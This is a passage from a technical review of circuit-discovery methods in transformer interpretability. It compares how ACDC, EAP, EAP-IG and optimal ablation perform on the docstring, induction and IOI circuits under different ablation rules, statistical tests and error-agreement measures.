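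$$\Delta L = (e' - e)^T \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

This estimate assumes that $L$ keeps its slope at the original signal as the signal changes to the corrupted one. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top $k$.

Syed and colleagues compared methods on the docstring, IOI and Greater-Than tasks. EAP had the highest AUC on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They also checked EAP's estimates of edge effects on the docstring model, which is small enough to ablate every edge individually. The estimates agreed poorly with the measured effects, accounting for only about 27% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. The worst outliers they examined were edges from the embedding, where the true effect levelled off as the signal approached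 its corrupted value.

EAP can recover circuits despite this because it only needs to rank edges roughly. Most edges have almost no effect, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two still separates them from the important ones. Syed and colleagues also tried running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the docstring task, this matched the key better than EAP alone, but the combination has two thresholds to vary, which gives it more opportunities to match the key by chance.

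Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, took a different approach and made each of ACDC's tests cheaper. Their method, PAHQ, stores most of the model's numbers with 8 bits and uses 32 bits only for the head whose edge is under test. In the four-layer model, this reduced the time for one run on IOI prompts from about four minutes to one. They reran the older methods for comparison, which gives a second set of docstring AUCs with KL divergence:

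| Method | 2023 study | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.982 | 0.95 |
| ACDC with PAHQ | – | 0.89 |
| SP | 0.937 | 0.83 |
| EAP | – | 0.83 |
| HISP | 0.805 | 0.81 |
| ACDC with 8 bits for all heads | – | 0.47 |

With 8-bit precision throughout, ACDC does no better than chance because rounding erases the small differences its tests rely on. PAHQ avoids most of this loss.

ACDC scores highest in both columns, but the scores are less stable. SP's differs by more than 0.1 between the two studies, over twice the gap between ACDC and SP in the first. Small differences between methods on this benchmark therefore mean little unless the same study ran both. The EAP figure is also hard to interpret. Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence has a gradient of zero when nothing has been ablated, so every edge should get an estimate of zero, and they used the task's own measure instead. It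 is unclear how EAP reached 0.83 with KL divergence in the rerun. The same question applies to HISP, whose formula contains the same kind of gradient.

### Contextual decomposition and the choice of heads

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, which uses the original eight heads as its key, introduces a method that splits a head's output into the average over corrupted prompts and the deviation from that average, and then carries the two parts separately through the later layers. If $\beta$ is the part that reaches a later head from the deviation, and $\gamma$ is the rest of that head's activation, the earlier head gets the score

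$$R = \frac{\lVert \beta \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The highest-scoring heads join the circuit, and the search continues backwards from them.

The method takes seconds, and its average AUC over docstring, IOI and Greater-Than is 0.97. EAP scored slightly lower on the two GPT-2 small tasks but not on docstring. Head-level AUC is a fairly coarse measure in a model as small as the docstring one. With eight heads in the key and 24 outside it, there are only 192 pairs to compare, and each misordered pair lowers the AUC by about 0.005.

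The docstring circuit that the method found is more informative than the average score. It has nine different heads:

- Five are in the key: 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6.
- Three are the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak added to improve their circuit: 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3.
- The last is head 0.0, one of the two heads whose removal had made the full model more accurate.

Scored against the key, the circuit has three misses (heads 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0) and four false positives, although three of the false positives have independent support. On prompts that the full model gets right, the circuit chooses the right name 57% of the time, slightly more often than the key's eight heads (54%) but less often than the set of eleven (66%).

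The absence of head 2.0 is surprising because that head carries the name of the previous argument to the right answer. The omission may be a misprint, since the published list includes head 1.4 twice and the paper gives the circuit's size as 31.3% of the model, or ten of 32 heads.

### Tests from 2026

The most recent docstring runs don't use the key to score edges. Zhang and colleagues ran the original ACDC code on prompts they generated themselves and got 129 edges at a threshold of 0.005, exactly half the 258 that Conmy and colleagues reported at the same threshold. The different prompts could explain the gap, but such an exact ratio might also come from a change in how the program counts edges. At a threshold of 0.02, Zhang and colleagues got 52 edges.

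They also tested EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. This corrects for some of the curvature that misled the straight-line estimate. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each circuit recovers, measured from an empty circuit, with corrupted activations as replacements:

| Circuit | Size | Share recovered |
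|---|---|---|
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 129 edges | 92% |
| ACDC, threshold 0.02 | 52 edges | 87% |
| EAP-IG | 500 edges | 84% |
| Original circuit | 8 heads | 77% |

ACDC needs about a tenth as many edges as EAP-IG to get a similar result, if the two programs count edges in the same way. This is probably the best current evidence that ACDC's slow, edge-by-edge search is still worth the time on a model of this size.

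Other recent methods have no docstring result. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports ROC curves for nodes on the two GPT-2 small tasks. Zhang and colleagues wanted to include Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, but its official code doesn't support attention-only models.

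## How much does the verdict depend on what replaces the removed parts?

The same circuit can score much better or worse depending on what replaces the removed parts. When a researcher cuts an edge, the head that received its signal still needs some input. Most of the docstring scores above come from tests that supplied activations from a prompt with different argument names.

### Six choices in one test

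Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. The table shows the choices Heimersheim and Janiak made when they tested their docstring heads, and those used in ACDC on the same task.

| Choice | Main options | Heimersheim and Janiak | ACDC on docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, inputs of heads, neurons | heads | heads with separate query, key and value inputs |
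| Component | nodes, edges, whole paths | nodes | edges |
| Replacement value | zeros, noise, a mean, another prompt | another prompt | another prompt |
| Token positions | all or specific ones | specific in the search, all in the final test | all |
| Direction | damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on the corrupted one | damage | damage |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside | everything outside |

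The two studies also used different corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak changed the names in the definition and the names in the docstring in separate experiments, while Conmy and colleagues changed both at once.

The direction of patching and the set of components patched matter because there are two ways to test whether a circuit is sufficient. A researcher can run the original prompt and damage everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's own activations. Restoring is more lenient because the stored activations come from a run in which every head was working. The stored output of head 3.0, for example, already includes whatever the other heads contributed to it. Restoring only heads 3.0 and 3.6 would probably recover much of the correct answer, although neither head can produce it without the earlier layers.

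Miller and colleagues list the docstring study as a restoring test in their overview of earlier work. This is probably a mistake, because their own appendix and the original post both describe damaging everything outside the circuit.

### The same docstring circuit under different rules

Miller and colleagues retested the docstring circuit, varying whether they removed nodes or edges, whether they replaced the missing signals with means or resampled values, and whether they included all positions or only those that belong to the circuit. In the original test, the eleven-head version was correct 58% of the time. In the edge-level tests, the circuit did significantly better with means than with resampled values. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had tested it at the edge level with resampled values, and more if they had done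 so with means.

Resampling is probably harsher here because it brings in competing names from one corrupted prompt, while a mean blends the names from many prompts and favours none of them strongly. A third case study by Miller and colleagues shows the effect clearly. A model has to say which of three sports an athlete plays, and the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. With every component ablated, accuracy is roughly 33% under means, which is chance, but 0% under resampling. Scoring below chance means that the resampled activations favour a wrong answer.

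Restricting the circuit to specific positions also had a large effect for both nodes and edges. Miller and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that the circuit performs significant computation at positions the original post doesn't mention. However, the node-based list in *Docstring official*, which documents their AutoCircuit library, lacks head 1.4 at the last `param`. If the case study used that list, a transcription error may be a simpler explanation for the low node-level score than a gap in the original account.

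The score also varied widely between prompts when it was based on the probability of the right name. On the IOI task, even the order of averaging mattered. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 0.2, averaging first gives 1.6 out of 2.05, or 78%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75% and 200%, or about 138%. Docstring prompts would be especially prone to this problem, because the full model's average logit difference is only 0.5 and must be close to zero on many of them.

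The score for the IOI circuit depends heavily on such choices. The circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable settings gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below zero.

### Zeros help on induction and hurt on docstrings

The two small models respond to zero ablation in opposite ways. On induction, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered circuits with generally lower loss when zeros replaced the missing signals. On docstrings, they repeated the ACDC run that had maximised the logit difference, with the same threshold of 0.067 but with zeros:

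| ACDC on docstrings, threshold 0.067 | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 98 | 177 |
| KL divergence | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| Mean logit difference | 0.32 | −2.895 |

The circuit found by replacing removed parts with zeros is 80% larger and worse on both measures. Its logit difference means the strongest wrong name is about 18 times as probable as the right one (e^2.895 ≈ 18). This is a single run, but a slightly unlucky choice of threshold can't explain a gap this large.

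The induction result surprised Conmy and colleagues, since zeros should be more destructive than corrupted activations. They suggest a possible explanation, which they do not report testing: the model contains heads that work against the behaviour, and zeros disrupt these heads more than corrupted activations do.

Two of the paper's own results suggest that the presence of harmful heads doesn't fully explain why replacing removed parts with zeros gave lower loss on the induction task. Zeros also gave lower loss on the copy of the model with shuffled weights, which can't perform induction and so has no heads that learned to oppose it. The docstring model does have harmful heads, such as 2.2, yet zeros made its circuits worse.

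More general interference would fit the induction results better. A resampled head still writes output from a different text into the residual stream, while a zeroed head writes nothing. Zeroing would also help in the shuffled model, where the heads' output is mostly noise. There is some evidence for such an effect in a larger model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a selection of heads in Llama-3B that performed very well with all other heads zeroed, although removing the selected heads did much less damage than removing those of a competing circuit. The paper concludes that a high score under zero ablation can come from redundancy or from silencing heads that interfere.

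The fixed frame of the prompts probably helps explain the docstring result. Every prompt has the same `def`, commas and `:param` lines, so corrupted activations still carry the information that an argument name comes next and which line is the latest. Zeroing removes this information along with the names, so the circuit has to supply it. Induction prompts are ordinary web text with no shared frame, so resampling preserves much less useful information. One could test this explanation by zeroing only the suspected harmful heads and resampling the rest, or by adding the frame's average signal back to the zeroed edges. Conmy and colleagues report neither experiment.

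### A correct key for one rule can be wrong for another

Miller and colleagues also ask whether a given set of prompts has a single best circuit. Their experiments on this question use the two compiled tracr models and don't include docstrings.

One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Information from the embedding about which tokens are x reaches an attention head through an MLP, while a direct edge from the embedding to the head carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the direct edge changes nothing and a search correctly removes it. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so a search has to keep the edge.

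Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their key but searched with resampled values, so ACDC seemed to do badly, with an AUC of 0.679 on this program and 0.200 on the one that reverses lists. With zeros, its AUC was 1.000 on both. Miller and colleagues instead kept resampling, changed the key to the edges that resampling requires, and made SP and HISP work on edges as ACDC does. All three methods then recovered the key perfectly. The low scores had come from using a key that did not match the replacement values in the search.

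The docstring key has the opposite bias. It leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, so it suits a search with corrupted names. Under zero ablation, a good method should find these heads, but finding them would lower its score. This may partly explain why docstring AUCs fall when zeros replace the corrupted activations, from 0.982 to 0.906 for ACDC and from 0.937 to 0.428 for SP. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 177-edge circuit also failed to reproduce the model, and that test doesn't use the key.

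A reference circuit is therefore correct only for a particular set of prompts and a particular replacement rule. "The docstring circuit" could mean just the parts that choose among argument names once the model is about to write one, or it could also include the parts that recognise a docstring. The 37-edge key is an attempt at the narrower circuit. A method that returned the broader one would have solved a different problem, but its AUC would look like that of a method that had made mistakes.

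### Fixing the rule

Researchers can still score circuits by choosing a rule in advance and reporting it. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers specified it, ablating edges if it is a set of edges and using specific positions if it has them. The question being studied should determine the replacement value. They suggest zeros for an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and means for one that takes this decision as given.

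*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to the prompts. It pairs every prompt with a fixed counterpart, because the counterpart largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterpart replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. *MIB* also scores methods separately on finding the parts that help performance and on finding all parts with a strong effect, including harmful ones. Whether a method was right to include head 2.2 in a docstring circuit would then depend on which score was used, not on an unstated preference.

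Using one replacement rule makes methods comparable, but a circuit found under that rule may still fail under others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, used corrupted activations as replacements throughout, then checked some circuits with mean activations. With means, a docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-1B kept an accuracy of 0.92, while those in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00. The choice of replacement can also change a paper's conclusions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under means, and it disappeared under zeros.

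Some results depend less on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to take over when others fail. Its AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether head outputs were replaced with zeros, means, resampled values or random noise, while a ranking based on ablating one head at a time varied from 0.603 to 0.753. Some recent papers also include such checks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures its effects under several replacement rules instead of assuming that one circuit holds for all of them.

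Studies disagree on which replacement rule is the most demanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with means, but describes the resulting circuits as unsatisfying and less complete. On docstring edges, Miller and colleagues found that means gave higher scores than activation patching.

### Learning the replacement

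One could also let an optimiser choose the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by observing that replacing a signal deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Resampling a docstring edge does both, because it removes the right names and brings in wrong ones.

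Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the distance between the two predictions, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

No replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Any extra damage from zeros, means or randomly resampled values must therefore come from spoofing, where the replacement passes misleading information to later parts of the model. Li and Janson search for the best constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

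On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeros for the median component, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as means. Most of the damage measured with those three replacements was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as a matched corrupted prompt, the kind of replacement that ACDC uses on docstrings, so a well-chosen corrupted prompt is already close to optimal for single components. The gap is wider for whole circuits: with 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best one under matched corrupted prompts.

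Circuits found by hand also look better under optimal ablation. Under the other rules, automated searches found smaller circuits with 70% to 85% less divergence than the manual ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29% for IOI and 42% for Greater-Than. Li and Janson see this as support for their rule, since thorough manual work should have found the important parts. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the manual circuits being good, so one can't then use the rule as independent evidence that they are.

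They ran their circuit experiments only on those two tasks in GPT-2 small, so it isn't known how the docstring or induction circuits would score. ACDC couldn't search with this rule, because the best constants change with every edge it removes and it would have to relearn them for each test. One could still learn constants for a finished circuit, such as the 37-edge key. This might show how much of its logit difference of −1.6 comes from competing names in the corrupted prompts.

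With learned constants, the verdict would still depend on the prompts. The constants are fitted to the task, so they can supply anything that all its prompts have in common, such as a general bias towards argument names. If each position had its own constant, the constants could also supply the signals from heads 0.2 and 0.4, and a search could again drop both heads.

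## Do the reference circuits pass statistical tests and reproduce the model's mistakes?

A faithfulness score is hard to judge on its own, whatever the replacement rule. The 37-edge docstring reference circuit has a logit difference of −1.6, which looks poor next to the full model's 0.48, but a random subgraph of the same size might do far worse. Shi and colleagues turned three common expectations of a circuit into statistical tests: that it performs as well as the model, that the model can't do the task without it, and that it has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to the two compiled tracr programs and to the induction, docstring, IOI and Greater-Than circuits.

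Each test has a null hypothesis, which Shi and colleagues rejected when the p-value fell below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A circuit passes if this hypothesis is not rejected, and rejection is less likely when there is little data.

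### Tests that start by assuming the circuit is good

*Equivalence.* Let $s$ be the score on one prompt: the logit difference for docstrings, and the log-probability of the right token for induction. If the circuit $C$ is as good as the model $M$, each should beat the other about half the time. The null hypothesis allows a margin of ten percentage points:

$$\left| P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

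The docstring circuit beat the model on 10% of prompts and the induction circuit on 3%, so both failed clearly. However, the test counts wins and ignores margins, so a circuit that fell very slightly short of the model on every prompt would do worse than one that was usually far behind but sometimes ahead.

In the independence test, the researchers removed the circuit and ran the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. To test it, they measured dependence with a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships, then shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts to see how often chance produced a value as high. The induction circuit passed (p = 0.669), and the docstring circuit failed (p = 0.01).

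A circuit can fail this test even if the remainder doesn't perform the task. Suppose the model gives a higher probability to common argument names such as `file` whatever the prompt contains. Both scores would then tend to be higher when the right answer is a common name, even if the remainder carried no information about the order of the arguments.

*Minimality.* For each edge $e$ in the circuit, the researchers measure how much its removal changes the score on average:

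$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, s(C) - s(C_{-e}) \,\big|$$

To decide whether a change is large enough to matter, the test compares it with the effect of removing edges that should be idle. It takes a random walk through the model's graph from the embedding to the output, adds that path to the circuit, and removes one of the newly added edges. This is repeated 1,000 times for each small model and 10,000 times for each GPT-2 small task. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge has a bigger effect than more than 90% of these random edges. Because many edges are tested, each one is held to a stricter significance level. The circuit fails if any of its edges is judged idle.

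The docstring circuit passes according to the published main text but not the appendix, where only induction and the compiled circuits pass and fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from random ones. The main text also reports that random edges have almost no effect in this model, which favours a pass because even a weak edge would stand out. But the appendix gives more specific evidence because it describes the individual edges. The result is best treated as unknown until someone reruns the test.

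### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also devised two tests that are more lenient, requiring only that a circuit do better than random ones. For each comparison, they drew 100 random circuits, building each by adding random paths from the embedding to the output until it reached a chosen number of edges. Because these circuits are made of complete paths, they are a fairer comparison than random sets of unconnected edges.

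In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges. For docstrings, this is about 410 edges, eleven times the 37 in the key. The two GPT-2 small circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model.

Even so, 30% is a fairly easy standard to meet. The main docstring route needs at least six edges: embedding to head 1.4, head 1.4 to head 2.0, head 1.4 to an argument mover, head 2.0 to the argument mover, embedding to the argument mover, and argument mover to output. If a random circuit kept each edge independently with a probability of 30%, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing all six.

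The other lenient test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was still true of every circuit except docstring.

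| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit beats the model) | pass | fail (3%) | fail (10%) | fail (24%) | fail (7%) |
| Independence (p-value) | pass (1.000) | pass (0.669) | fail (0.01) | fail (0.01) | fail (0.000) |
| Minimality | pass | pass | unclear | fail | fail |
| Size of the random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
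| More harmful to remove than a random circuit from the rest of the model | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| More harmful to remove than a random circuit from the whole model | – | yes | no | yes | yes |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction because their output is identical to the model's. In the published summary of the three strict tests, a tick marks a pass, although the caption wrongly defines it as a rejected null hypothesis.

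Shi and colleagues noticed a flaw in the removal test. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the entire model's activations with those from the corrupted prompt did *less* damage than replacing only the circuit's. This pattern disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

The induction circuit has the best record of the four trained circuits, but the test conditions favored it. ACDC found this circuit using zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues also tested it with zero ablation, on the same 40 sequences of web text. ACDC deletes every edge with a small effect, so a circuit it finds is likely to pass a minimality test under the same conditions. The other three circuits were found manually and tested with corrupted prompts. With only 40 sequences, the independence test may also have missed a real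 dependence in the induction case. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests overlook a bad circuit.

### How bad is the worst case?

A circuit can do well on average and still fail completely on some prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) computed the KL divergence separately for each of a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts. It tested the docstring, IOI and Greater-Than circuits this way, but not the induction circuit.

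The paper pairs original and corrupted prompts in two ways. Matched pairs follow the original benchmarks and change only the relevant words. For docstrings, the paper says that only the names in the docstring change, but its examples also change three names in the function definition. Mixed pairs can combine any original prompt with any corrupted one, so the function's name and the descriptions also differ.

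| KL divergence from the full model | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: mean | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs: median | 1.11 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 4.57 | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 9.97 | 8.83 | 0.60 |
| Mixed pairs: mean | 3.91 | 5.15 | 2.09 |
| Mixed pairs: maximum | 12.07 | 14.64 | 5.31 |

The docstring circuit is the least faithful of the three on matched pairs, on average and in the worst case. Its maximum divergence is 9.19 standard deviations above its mean. More than three quarters of the docstring pairs have a higher divergence than the worst Greater-Than pair, although the comparison between tasks is only rough.

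A sample can't establish the true maximum, because a rare prompt outside it might be worse. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore also give a guarantee for percentiles. Take $n$ independent samples and sort them. To estimate the $p$-th percentile $x_p$ cautiously, use the value $\hat{x}_p$ slightly further up the list, at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. This is high enough unless too many of the samples happened to fall below the true percentile, so

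$$P(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,049 samples, for example, the value at the 99.5% mark is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with a probability of 95%. The matched pairs are independent samples. The mixed pairs combine only 1,000 original prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, so the researchers treat them cautiously as 1,000 samples.

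Seven of the ten worst mixed docstring pairs share the same corrupted prompt. Its function takes the arguments `file`, `filename`, `files` and `line`, among others, and the circuit predicts `file`, a name that doesn't occur in the original prompt. Only the parts of the model outside the circuit receive the corrupted prompt, so the signal for `file` must come from them. Presumably these parts also promote argument names from the original prompt when the model runs normally, which would mean they contribute to its prediction. But the researchers could not statistically confirm any explanation of why the circuit does so much worse on some docstring prompts than on others.

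In the matched pairs, the failures look more like choosing a wrong name from the right set of candidates. In eight of the ten worst examples, the circuit's first choice is a wrong name from the original prompt. The worst published example has a divergence of 8.73, which implies that the circuit gives the correct answer, `tag`, a probability of roughly one in 6,000. The model gives `tag` about 99%, while the circuit gives a higher probability to `result`, another argument of the same function.

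In all ten, the full model chooses the right name. This is partly because KL divergence weights each token by the model's probability, so it is largest where the model is confident and the circuit disagrees. It is therefore better at finding successes that the circuit fails to reproduce than at finding the model's mistakes, which the model often makes with less confidence.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

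Zhang and colleagues looked at the mistakes directly. They first recorded which name the full docstring model chose on each of 10,000 prompts, counting only the right name and 13 wrong ones as candidates. The model was right on 6,464 prompts and wrong on 3,536. They then ran each circuit on the same prompts and computed two rates. If $\hat{y}_M$ is the model's choice, $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's and $y$ the right answer,

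$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \ne y)$$

When the model predicts a wrong name, the circuit has to predict the *same* wrong name. Predicting the right name or a different wrong one counts as a disagreement.

The table gives $A_{\text{ok}}$ and then $A_{\text{err}}$ in percent. The last column uses the learned constants of Li and Janson's optimal ablation.

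| Task and circuit | Means | Corrupted prompts | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring: original eight heads | 77.1 / 35.8 | 47.2 / 38.9 | 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Docstring: ACDC, 52 edges | 74.8 / 37.2 | 59.0 / 42.0 | 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Docstring: ACDC, 129 edges | 67.7 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 83.4 / 41.5 |
| Docstring: EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 60.0 |
| IOI: original 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
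| IOI: ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| IOI: EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| IOI: Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

With mean ablation, the eight docstring heads reproduce more than three quarters of the model's right answers but little more than a third of its errors. With corrupted prompts, the gap between the two rates shrinks from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the rate for right answers falls by about 30 points. The rate for errors rises by only three points.

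The average logit difference does not reveal this. With mean ablation, the eight heads recover 102% of it, but they make the same choice as the model on only 62% of prompts (the two rates weighted by number of prompts). The EAP-IG circuit recovers only 65% of the logit difference but makes the same choice 67% of the time. Most docstring work has relied on the average logit difference, which ranks these two circuits in the opposite order from how often they match the model's choices.

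EAP-IG is also the only method here whose docstring circuit matches the model's errors at least as often as its right answers, though not with learned constants. Size may explain part of this, since agreement on errors rises under all three replacement rules as the circuits grow from 52 to 129 to 500 edges. A larger circuit keeps more of the model, including parts that cause its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not compare EAP-IG and ACDC at equal size on docstrings, so we can't tell from these figures which method captures errors better.

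The IOI gap is much wider, but a low percentage means something different there because IOI has only two candidates, the two names in the sentence. A circuit that doesn't repeat the model's error must have given the right answer, so the 26 heads correct about 85% of the model's mistakes when the other heads are mean-ablated. On docstrings, picking at random from the 14 candidates would match only about 7% of the model's errors, so 35.8% is well above chance. The published docstring figures don't separate the errors the circuit corrects from those it replaces with a different wrong answer.

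### The same threshold, half the edges

ACDC produced the 129-edge circuit at a threshold of 0.005. Conmy and colleagues had found 258 edges at the same threshold with a similar set-up. Both groups used the original ACDC code on the same model, minimised KL divergence, and corrupted the prompts by randomising the names in both the definition and the docstring.

A different way of counting can't explain the whole gap. The original count includes links inside heads, but the model has only 96 of those, so at least 162 of the 258 edges must connect separate components.

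Zhang and colleagues switched off two options in the code. One removes redundant edges, so switching it off can only increase the number of edges. The other applies the threshold to the absolute change in divergence, so it presumably keeps edges whose removal brings the circuit closer to the model. If the original run had used this option, it could have kept more edges, but the algorithm Conmy and colleagues published doesn't include it.

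The remaining difference is the prompts. Conmy and colleagues took theirs from Heimersheim and Janiak's notebook, while Zhang and colleagues generated new ones and set aside 3,000 for finding circuits. Averages over a small batch are noisy, which can push edges with no real effect over a threshold as low as 0.005. This could explain the larger circuit in Conmy and colleagues' study if they used a small batch, as they did for IOI with 50 prompts. Neither paper explains the difference in circuit size, but running both sets of prompts through the same version of the code would probably show whether the prompts caused it.

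### Are the errors just close calls?

A model's errors are often near ties, where a small disturbance can change the outcome, so a circuit might miss many errors only because it reproduces all close decisions badly. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by a similar margin, measured as the difference between the two highest candidate logits. The margins within a pair could differ by at most 0.1, which kept 3,534 of the 3,536 docstring errors and 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

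For the eight docstring heads with means, agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 72.9%, leaving a gap of 37 points, so close calls explain only a small part of the difference. With corrupted prompts, the gap fell from 8 to 4 points. The EAP-IG circuit moved further in the other direction. With means, it now matched 69.4% of the errors but only 56.7% of the comparable right answers. All twelve IOI gaps remained, although the EAP-IG gap with means fell from 57 to 40 points.

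The control is imperfect for docstrings because it uses only the top two of 14 candidates. A prompt with four nearly tied names is probably easier to disturb than a prompt with two, even if the margin between the top two is the same.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. The model made errors on only about 1% of the IOI prompts used to find circuits, so a search could reduce its average loss without reproducing those errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an IOI search with ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On docstrings, the model made errors on about a third of the prompts used to find circuits, and the 52-edge ACDC circuit still failed to reproduce most errors.

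### Restoring the parts that cause mistakes

The docstring circuit can reasonably be defended as an explanation of one ability even if it rarely reproduces the model's errors. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to explain how the model finds the next argument, and its mistakes may come from other mechanisms that interfere. Low agreement on errors would then show that their account is limited without showing that any of it is wrong. The circuit would still be unsuitable for finding out why a model gave a wrong answer, which is the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind.

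Their case study on IOI suggests that the missing parts can be found. Starting from the 26 heads, they searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position and selected 63 additions to reproduce more of the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model on its errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Agreement on errors reached at most 41.3% with random additions of a similar structure, and 20.4% when they biased the circuit towards the wrong name with the same loss of right answers.

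They then traced how the additions produced 137 newly matched errors. Part of the effect came from the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". Replacing the information from the object with that of "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's earlier finding that the IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace. The circuit's published explanation has no role for the object. A second effect came from early heads that change how later heads retrieve the right name, and it was enough to reproduce the error on 35 prompts.

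Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the two effects occur beyond the tasks and settings they tested. They describe matching the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could reach the same wrong answer in a different way. They did not test induction, and they left out Greater-Than because the model makes no errors on it.

No one has reported a similar search on docstrings. Heads 2.2 and 0.0 are an obvious place to start, because the eight-head circuit contains neither and they probably cause some of the full model's errors, since it is more accurate without them. Adding them to the circuit and measuring agreement on errors again would take only a few runs of a small model.

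## Does the method that wins on the small models also win on larger ones?

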